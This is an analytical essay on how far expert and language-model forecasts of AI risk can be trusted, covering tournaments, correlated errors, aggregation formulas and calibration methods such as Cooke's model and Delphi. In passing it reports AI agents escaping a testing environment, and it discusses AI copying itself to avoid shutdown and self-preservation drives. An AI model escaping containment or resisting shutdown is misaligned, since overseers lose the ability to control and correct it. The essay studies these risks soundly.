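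A former Olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest told Christiano that an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. He was right about that in 2025. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's and OpenAI's systems both failed only on problem 6. The medallist's explanation held up less well. He had expected this difference to come from programs built for particular kinds of problem, such as geometry, and thought that a general problem-solver would have much less of an advantage on the easier problems, but Gemini is a general model.

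Another commenter said 30%. When asked for his reasoning, he said he had only an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. His forecast was better than those of Christiano, Yudkowsky and both groups in the tournament, who made theirs months later and had more information. His intuition may have drawn on real knowledge, but many people gave opinions about the bet, and some were likely to be close whatever happened. We would need to see many more of his forecasts to know whether he had knowledge or luck.

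### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI test scores, but people can overestimate how useful AI is. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers chose real tasks from software projects they knew well. After they defined each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. METR used screen recordings to check that they followed this rule.

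Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). But *AI coding tools and productivity* reports that after the trial, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

These people knew their work and saw the results every day, but this experience didn't correct them. A programmer who finishes a task with AI finds out how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Kahneman and Klein would say that she gets no feedback on the comparison, although she gets plenty on everything else. The same is true of a researcher inside an AI company who feels that the latest model has doubled her output.

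The result applies to AI tools from early 2025, and METR has since tried to update it. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger than it measured.

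A programmer who has believed in a 20% gain since early 2025 might therefore be right by now, because the tools have improved rather than her judgment of them.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because someone might use AI to quickly make a chart that wasn't worth making. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to doubt the survey estimates.

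METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from it to discount their impressions, they may have discounted them too much, or AI may have been less able to help with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

An expert's p(doom) may depend both on her forecasts of AI's test scores and on her sense of how much AI speeds up her own work. The record suggests that her forecasts will be too low, while her sense of the speedup may lead her to think automated AI research is closer than it is. She can make both mistakes at once, because AI can do well on a test before it is equally useful in a messy project.

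### Forecasts of danger

Almost all the AI forecasts that have been scored are about capabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback on their accuracy, and that short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Michie, for example, also asked in his poll about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. More than fifty years later, nobody can say which group judged the risk better.

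Some of the 2022 tournament's questions about danger, on bioweapons and nuclear weapons, now have answers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations suggested that a few such questions can't show who overstates small risks. If one person gives each of ten independent disasters a 5% chance, another gives each 0.5%, and none of them happens, the likelihood ratio favours the second person by only about 1.6 to 1.

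Incidents with AI agents might provide faster feedback. When OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment in July 2026, researchers who had warned about such behaviour could fairly say they had expected something like it. But none of the scored forecast sets described above includes a question about such an incident. Without probabilities recorded beforehand, we can't distinguish people who foresaw that particular danger from people who warn about everything.

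More forecasting questions are due to be settled by 2030. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried experts and sceptical forecasters looked for questions that would be settled by then and would most change their views of existential risk. The tournament also has questions due in 2030, but several of those on AI are again about capabilities. On one of these, experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

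Forecasts of capabilities bear on the first premise of Carlsmith's argument. AI has repeatedly done better on tests than forecasters expected, so sceptics who were calm because advanced AI seemed far away have reason to be more worried. The surprises are much less informative for those who were calm because they expect such systems to be easy to control, since a gold medal in mathematics is very little evidence about how easily a system can be controlled.

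## Disagreement and shared sources among experts

Nobody has a record of judging AI's dangers correctly, so a listener may prefer to average many experts' opinions rather than trust one. Averages are often more accurate than individuals because people's mistakes cancel out, but this works only if they make different mistakes. Experts on AI risk often share employers, friends and reading, so they may make the same ones. They also disagree so widely that the average depends heavily on how the listener calculates it.

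### The persuasion tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the scored forecasts of AI progress, also included questions about human extinction. Its organisers wanted participants to change each other's minds. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered to team up superforecasters with subject experts. Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their own forecasts and explanations.

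Nobody can wait until 2100 to award a prize. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. There were also prizes for good written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median estimates of what AI will do by 2100:

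| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Cause extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The median estimated probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the experts, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

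Yet the two groups mostly agreed on what to do. When the organisers asked them to divide extra money or researchers among various risks, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% can still think that too few people are working on the risk.

### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants in the first study had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and had too many other questions to answer. A second study, in April and May 2023, gave people more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median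 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall overstates how far the sceptics persuaded the worried group. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

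The sceptics and the worried group could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics putting the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed on how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

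The sceptics estimated a 30% chance of a broader set of disasters, including very low human well-being, within the next thousand years, and the worried group estimated 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and severity.

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises in such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The definition of existential catastrophe mattered in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. One reader of the study's summary objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, because AI could seize power while the economy grew and many people stayed alive. The researchers had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The sceptics' median was 1%, eight times their figure for existential catastrophe,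 but the worried group's was 32%.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Better cruxes are hard to find because of the averaging rule, under which each person's expected future credence equals her current one. Two opponents can therefore expect an answer to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

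### Why so few people moved

If two groups understand each other's arguments and their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 150, something besides those arguments must separate them. Rosenberg and colleagues mention worldviews that are hard to put into words. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. People may learn over many years which kinds of argument to trust, without being able to say how they learned it.

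So tacit grounds probably contributed to the disagreement, but that doesn't make them knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that these grounds weren't specifically about AI. A feel for how AI systems behave wouldn't help anyone much in estimating the risk of nuclear war. A general sense that the world is fragile would explain the pattern better, although some of it may come from people who expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

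Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation: participants may have been looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result will embarrass them soon. This would make the lack of movement less puzzling than if they had been weighing the evidence as Bayes's rule requires. Consistent with this, the people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The first finding also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

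Participants in the tournament also gave more mundane reasons for how little their views had changed. One recalled that feedback on his forecasts often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated questions, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The second study was smaller and included video calls, yet its participants hardly changed their views either. However, the researchers had chosen them because they disagreed, and people recruited as sceptics may find it awkward to change their minds.

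All these explanations predict the same stalemate, so the stalemate can't tell us how much the experts know that they can't express.

### Two clusters of opinion

Field found a similar divide among the 111 people he surveyed. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and looked at which answers went together. People in one cluster, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that anyone can turn them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the risk. People in the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These clusters are only tendencies, and 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

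A listener should be careful not to count clustered beliefs as separate evidence. Someone who pictures AI as a tool will probably give reassuring answers to all three questions in the first cluster, but those answers may all depend on that one picture.

Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with different goals would seek the same means. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low, since roughly another 16% knew a little about it and some of the rest knew its name.

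People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field also had respondents read a short passage, either a warning about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and their views barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but together with the eight-week collaboration, the result counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

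### A hundred experts or three

Suppose a hundred people measure a long hall with tape measures, and each is typically wrong by 10 centimetres. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 1 centimetre. But suppose all the tapes came from the same factory, which may have made them slightly too long or too short. The variance of each measurement, meaning its average squared error, is 100. Say 30 of this comes from the factory and 70 from each person's own slips. Averaging a hundred measurements reduces the 70 to 0.7 but does not reduce the 30. The variance of the average is then 30.7, so it is typically wrong by about 5.5 centimetres. Three or four people with tapes from different factories would do about as well.

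In this example, any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, because they share 30% of the variance. In general, if $n$ experts have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. For a hundred experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Experts asked | Worth, if correlation is 0.1 | If 0.3 | If 0.6 |
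|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors about AI risk are, because measuring that would require knowing the right answers. The spread of expert opinion can't be used to work it out either. An error that all the experts share doesn't change the spread, just as people whose tape measures are all 5 centimetres too short agree with each other as closely as people whose tape measures are correct.

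The 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question about AI risk in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%, with a sampling margin of error just over one percentage point. That margin reflects how precisely the survey measured the opinions of researchers like those who replied. If their errors about the risk itself had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the spread of their answers would imply a typical shared error of about 15 percentage points, which surveying more researchers would not reduce.

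The wording of a question can be a shared source of error. According to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report, when the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people asked to give the chance of extinction as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. An employee of the Institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the wording, but the tournament hadn't tested whether they were.

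Experts also lose independence by listening to each other. Suppose a hundred researchers take turns saying whether a system is dangerous, and each has a private hunch that is right two times in three. The first two both say that it is dangerous. The third has a hunch that it is safe, but she reasonably thinks that two hunches outweigh one, so she also says "dangerous". Everyone after her follows the first two for the same reason. The hundred warnings then contain no more information than the first two. Two such hunches are both wrong one time in nine, and when that happens, all hundred researchers are wrong.

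A listener can often learn more by asking experts from separate circles than by asking more experts from the same circle. If a hundred experts all have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they are equivalent to 3.3 independent experts. If they come instead from two circles of fifty, with the same correlation inside each circle and none between them, they are equivalent to 6.4.

### What experts have in common

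Experts on AI risk have at least three things in common that could each make their estimates too high or too low.

Experts' views on AI risk may partly reflect how they came to be in their group. Many safety researchers chose their field because AI already worried them. But someone who thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so the people who stay in ordinary machine learning may be calmer than the evidence warrants. In one forecasting tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members often regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might have raised their estimates.

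The superforecasters did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that they were better only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

Employers can also bias experts' risk estimates in either direction. A company that sells AI wants customers to feel safe, but it may also benefit if investors believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, or if strict rules keep out smaller competitors.

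Experts' views also depend on what they have read. Many worried people learned the main arguments from the same few writers and may have absorbed the same mistake, while many academics in Field's survey hardly knew these arguments and may have overlooked the same danger. But people who share a source can all be right. Nearly every mathematician learned from the same short proof that there are infinitely many primes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the proof, but the proof is sufficient. When experts agree because they have read the same argument, a listener should check the argument rather than count how many experts accept it.

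In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would follow their peers mainly because a change of mind suggests there is new information. That is a good reason to follow them, but if ten colleagues become more worried after one of them sees an alarming test, a listener should count their worry as one piece of evidence rather than ten.

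A listener can allow for these influences by relying less on the average and changing her mind more readily when she meets evidence from outside the group. She can't correct for them by raising or lowering every p(doom), because they push in both directions.

### Choosing an average

Suppose a listener trusts a sceptic who says 0.1% and a worried expert who says 25% equally. Their simple average is 12.6%. She could instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

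$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75}} \approx 0.018$$

These odds correspond to a probability of 1.8%. An expensive safety measure that is worth having only when the risk is above 10% would be justified under the first method but not the second, even though neither expert has changed her mind.

The simple average is right if the listener thinks that one of two experts has judged the evidence correctly but has no idea which. If one of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, that estimate alone contributes 12.5 percentage points to the average. Simple averages also give the same total whether the listener adds up the outcomes before or after averaging. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control without extinction, while another gives 1% and 49%. The geometric method gives 1% and 9% for the two outcomes, or 10% together.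 But if the listener first adds up each expert's figures to get 2% and 50%, the same method gives 12.5%. The simple average is 26% either way.

The main argument for the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether the listener applies new evidence before or after combining the estimates. Suppose both experts see a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4. The sceptic moves from 0.1% to 0.4% and the worried expert from 25% to 57%, so their simple average is 29%. If the listener instead averages first and then applies the finding to her 12.6%, she gets 36%. The geometric method gives 6.8% in either order.

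The geometric method also reflects how confident a sceptic is. If she says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the simple average stays at about 12.5%, while the geometric one falls from 1.8% to 0.18%. This is an advantage if she has good evidence for such a small number, but a serious flaw if she picked it carelessly. A single answer of 0% reduces the result to zero however many people answer, and some researchers gave that answer to AI Impacts.

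The median avoids that problem, but it depends on who is included. In a group of 12 sceptics and 11 worried people, the median is a sceptic's answer, but if two sceptics leave, it becomes a worried person's answer.

None of these methods accounts for how much evidence the experts share. Suppose two experts each estimate a risk at 1%, then raise the estimate to 10% after making a discovery. Any average of their estimates is 10%. But if the discoveries are independent, each has a likelihood ratio of 11, and someone who knew both should estimate the risk at 55%. If both experts made the same discovery, she should estimate it at 10%. So it makes sense to ask the experts what changed their estimates before choosing a formula.

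A simple average seems the better way to combine the sceptic's and the worried expert's estimates, because the listener is mainly unsure which of them to believe. This holds only if she has no reason to prefer one. If she thinks the sceptic is 90% likely to be right, a weighted average gives her an estimate of 2.6%.

### Whether to move towards an equal

An expert who takes part in such a disagreement has a harder problem, because one of the estimates is her own. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill equally and each work out the share in their head. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets 43 dollars and the other 45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, and consider the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own. Philosophers call this view conciliationism. It implies that if the sceptics and the worried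 experts regarded each other as equally good judges, they should have moved a long way towards each other.

Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts. If one friend added correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better support for her answer, and she would give up some of that support by treating the two answers as equal. Kelly is right, but the friend who made the mistake also believes he added correctly, so neither can easily use Kelly's point to decide whose answer to trust.

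Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis disagreed about free will, although Lewis knew and understood all of van Inwagen's arguments. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked and that he couldn't communicate. An AI researcher who can't fully articulate her reasons could claim the same kind of insight, but so could her critics. Such claims help resolve the disagreement only if there is independent evidence of who has the insight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* doesn't provide such evidence, since it found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on near-term questions.

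Adam Elga defends giving the views of equally good judges as much weight as one's own, but he points out that people in messy disputes rarely see their opponents as equals. They usually disagree about many related matters too, and each side takes this as a sign of the other's poor judgement. This fits the adversarial collaboration, in which one side trusted long theoretical arguments and the other didn't. But a person who judges others by how far they agree with her will never count anyone who disagrees as an equal. A fairer test is how much she would have trusted their judgement before she heard their views on AI.

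Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance shows. One thought that supporters of a complicated argument should trust it less if careful people spend many hours on it and still find it weak. Another replied that the researchers had selected these superforecasters for their low estimates. This weakens the first reader's point considerably, though the superforecasters could still have changed their estimates somewhat after 80 hours.

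The sceptics were also surprisingly confident in their final estimate of 0.12%. If a sceptic thinks there is even a 5% chance that the worried group is right about the evidence and the risk is 20%, her own estimate should be at least 1%. To stay at 0.12%, she has to put that chance at 0.6% or less. Few people have good reason to be so sure that a group of informed opponents is wrong. The worried group's estimate of 20% is compatible with more doubt, because someone who started at 40% could reach 20% by giving the sceptics an even chance of being right.

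### A poll of language models

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. The models' close agreement would be impressive if they were independent experts.

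The models probably all learned from the same published estimates of AI risk. The medians in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave 10% in his book *The Precipice*. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 answers together would be worth 1.1 independent experts, and someone who had already read the surveys would learn even less from them.

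Two of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. When models reasoned for longer, their best guess hardly changed, but the upper end of their likely range rose by a few percentage points. Newer models are probably more capable than older ones at the same price, but their estimates were no higher. This counts against one possible explanation, that more capable models have some insight into what systems like them can do. Expensive models may instead have absorbed more of what worried people have written.

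Kauk suggests testing whether models' estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data, and whether the estimates vary with the models' measured abilities. An estimate of 10% from a model trained without such figures would be more interesting, though its training data would probably still include the arguments behind them.

Until someone runs such a test, the models' answers are best read as a rough summary of what people have written. Those answers could also make human experts less independent. If researchers consult a language model before they answer the next survey, some will repeat the results of the last survey.

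## Methods for calibrating expert judgement

To find out whether probabilities from experts or language models are reliable, we have to compare them with what happened, usually by calculating a score. Asking more experts or models is no substitute for this comparison.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives 90% to each of ten claims, and seven of them are true. Each true claim adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81, so her average is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25. If she had said 70% every time, she would have scored 0.21.

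More generally, if she gives the probability $q$ to a set of claims and a share $f$ of them are true, her score on that set is

$$(q-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

Suppose an expert gives the same probability to each of twenty claims, of which 14 are true. Her Brier score, the average squared difference between her probabilities and the outcomes (1 for true, 0 for false), is the sum of two parts, and lower is better. The first part measures miscalibration. It is 0.04 if she says 90% and zero if she says 70%. The second part is 0.21 either way, and she can reduce it only by telling the true claims from the false ones. Suppose a colleague gives 90% to ten of the claims, of which nine are true, and 50% to the other ten, of which five are true. He is as well calibrated as someone who says 70% to all twenty, but he scores 0.17 instead of 0.21.

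The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a proper scoring rule, so an expert who is 70% sure gets the best expected score by saying 70%. The absolute difference lacks this property. Under it, the same expert's expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, which would reward her for exaggerating.

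The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors about rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is ten times too high, but her expected score is worse by less than 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is stricter. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If the disaster happens, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1%, and infinite for 0%. Forecasters receive these large penalties only if the disaster happens.

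### What feedback and training can improve

Most experts don't get daily feedback as meteorologists do, but even a short course can help them. In the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project gave some participants a tutorial of less than an hour on subjects such as choosing past cases for comparison. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the tutorial had improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. An improvement of 10% would lower a score of 0.21 to about 0.19.

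Correcting an expert's overconfidence is easier than teaching her which claims to doubt. If she learns that her 90% claims come true 70% of the time, she can start saying 70%, or a listener can make the correction for her. This improves her Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.25 to 0.21. To match a colleague who scores 0.17, she would have to learn which claims to doubt. The correction also applies only to claims like the ones she was tested on, so we can't use it to decide whether her 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe should be 1% or 20%.

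### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how much they know. Analysts have used it in fields such as nuclear safety, aviation and public health. The method starts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. According to *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, an expert usually answers each question with three numbers, her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the question is how many people caught a certain illness last year, she might be 5% sure the number was below 200, 50% sure it was below 500 and 95% sure it was below 900.

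These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the bins should catch about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. For $N$ seed questions, the analyst calculates

$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of true answers that fell in bin $i$ and $p_i$ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, get a result at least this large. It is therefore a p-value, and a high one is good.

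An expert could do well on this test by giving enormously wide ranges of the right kind, so a second score measures how informative she is. It compares her distribution with a flat one over the whole scale, using $\sum p_i \ln(p_i/r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the share of the scale that bin $i$ covers. The product of the two scores gives her weight. Here are two experts with twenty seed questions each, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

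| | Lena | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Typical 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Share of the total weight | 98.5% | 1.5% |

Viktor's ranges are half as wide as Lena's, but they miss the truth eight times out of twenty instead of the expected two, so he loses nearly all his influence. This happens in Cooke's model because the information score, which rewards narrow ranges, varies less between experts than the calibration score. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls a factor of two in the information score a very noticeable difference, while calibration scores can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions on the questions that nobody can answer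 yet.

An expert's calibration score depends heavily on the number of seed questions. If Viktor had answered only ten and missed in the same proportions, his score would have been about 0.10, and he would have kept much more of his influence. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the decision analyst Robert Clemen's suggestion that the model probably needs more than ten. But each extra question takes up the experts' time.

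### Does the weighting work?

Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens found that teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than its students on technical questions. They also compared performance weights with a simple average. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes two objections to that comparison. Cooke and Goossens judged the methods by the product of calibration and information, which is the quantity Cooke's weights are built from. They also used the same seed questions that had determined the weights, so the comparison couldn't show how the methods would do on new ones.

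Eggstaff and colleagues dealt with the second objection by splitting the seed questions in each of 62 studies in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the other to test them. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, written by researchers who had used Cooke's model to forecast sea-level rise, says that the resulting comparison with equal weights is clear without further argument. But Eggstaff and colleagues compared the methods by the product of the two scores, so the first objection still applies. They also tested the weights on new seed questions of the same kind, and success on those doesn't guarantee success on the questions the experts were hired to answer.

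Other critics point out that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, and that the weights depend on which seeds the analyst chooses. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) adds a problem that matters for AI. The test treats the seeds as independent, so a single event that affects many answers can give a well-calibrated expert a very low score. Suppose twenty seeds all concern AI test scores in the same year, and one unexpected advance pushes eight of them above her 95th percentile. Even if the other twelve are split evenly between her two middle bins, her calibration score is about 0.00003, because the test treats the eight results as separate surprises. The paper proposes a correction, but the analyst still has to know how strongly the seeds are related.

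### A fair seed question for AI risk

According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts reply but that somebody will know later. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* adds that seeds should be closely related to the questions of interest. Such seeds are easy to find in some fields. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator asked experts about past changes in food prices and then about future ones.

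There are no past AI takeovers to ask about, so the seed questions used to test experts' calibration would have to come from related topics. An analyst could ask in what percentage of 500 test runs a forthcoming model will use a password it was told to leave alone, how many hours an outside team will need to break a new safeguard, or how many days a regulator will take to respond to the next serious incident. Each question would have a numerical answer within a year or so. Experts who work at the company concerned may already know some of the answers and should skip those questions.

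The choice of seed questions could easily favour one side, so worried and sceptical researchers should each write half of them, and many should have answers that may be zero. The questions should also cover different companies, kinds of behaviour and institutions, so that one surprise doesn't decide the result.

Even a good set of calibration questions would test only some of the judgements behind a p(doom). A researcher who predicts very well how long safeguards last deserves extra weight on that subject. Giving her the same weight on whether a far more capable system would seize power assumes that her skill carries over, which is the point in dispute. Cooke's model also requires experts to give percentiles for a quantity, but "Will AI cause human extinction?" is a yes-or-no question.

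### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer again after seeing the group's answers, but the study doesn't test the experts. The answers are anonymous, which makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and they come with written reasons, which help people notice when they have misread the question. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* objects that the method tries to eliminate uncertainty by forcing experts to agree.

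In the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each of 272 AI experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers averaged the results. They looked for consensus only on who was vulnerable and who was responsible. Consensus required at least 90% of the ratings on a five-point scale to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it.

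The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Later questionnaires were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved effort but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. By the end, participants still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause one within five years, or 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The researchers describe such figures as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They hope that adversarial collaboration might resolve the remaining disagreement, but the eight-week collaboration between sceptics and worried experts gives little reason to expect this.

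The five-year horizon at least makes it possible to check the panel's forecasts. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10% and the other six more than 5%, so on average it expected at least two of them to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. If none does, that would be evidence against the panel's forecasts but would not refute them. If the risks were independent and had exactly those minimum probabilities, the chance that none would cause a catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 11%. The risks are probably correlated, which would make that chance higher.

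### The IDEA protocol and AI risk models

The IDEA protocol, named for its steps "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a variant of Delphi. Experts first study a question and answer it alone. They then discuss their differences and answer again, and the analyst combines the second answers without requiring the experts to agree. For each quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Experts who have to think about both extremes are less likely to give too narrow a range.

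*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. It divides the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. Experts suppose that a certain test problem is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group using that model is to develop a particular type of malware. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. They also do simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning. A single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

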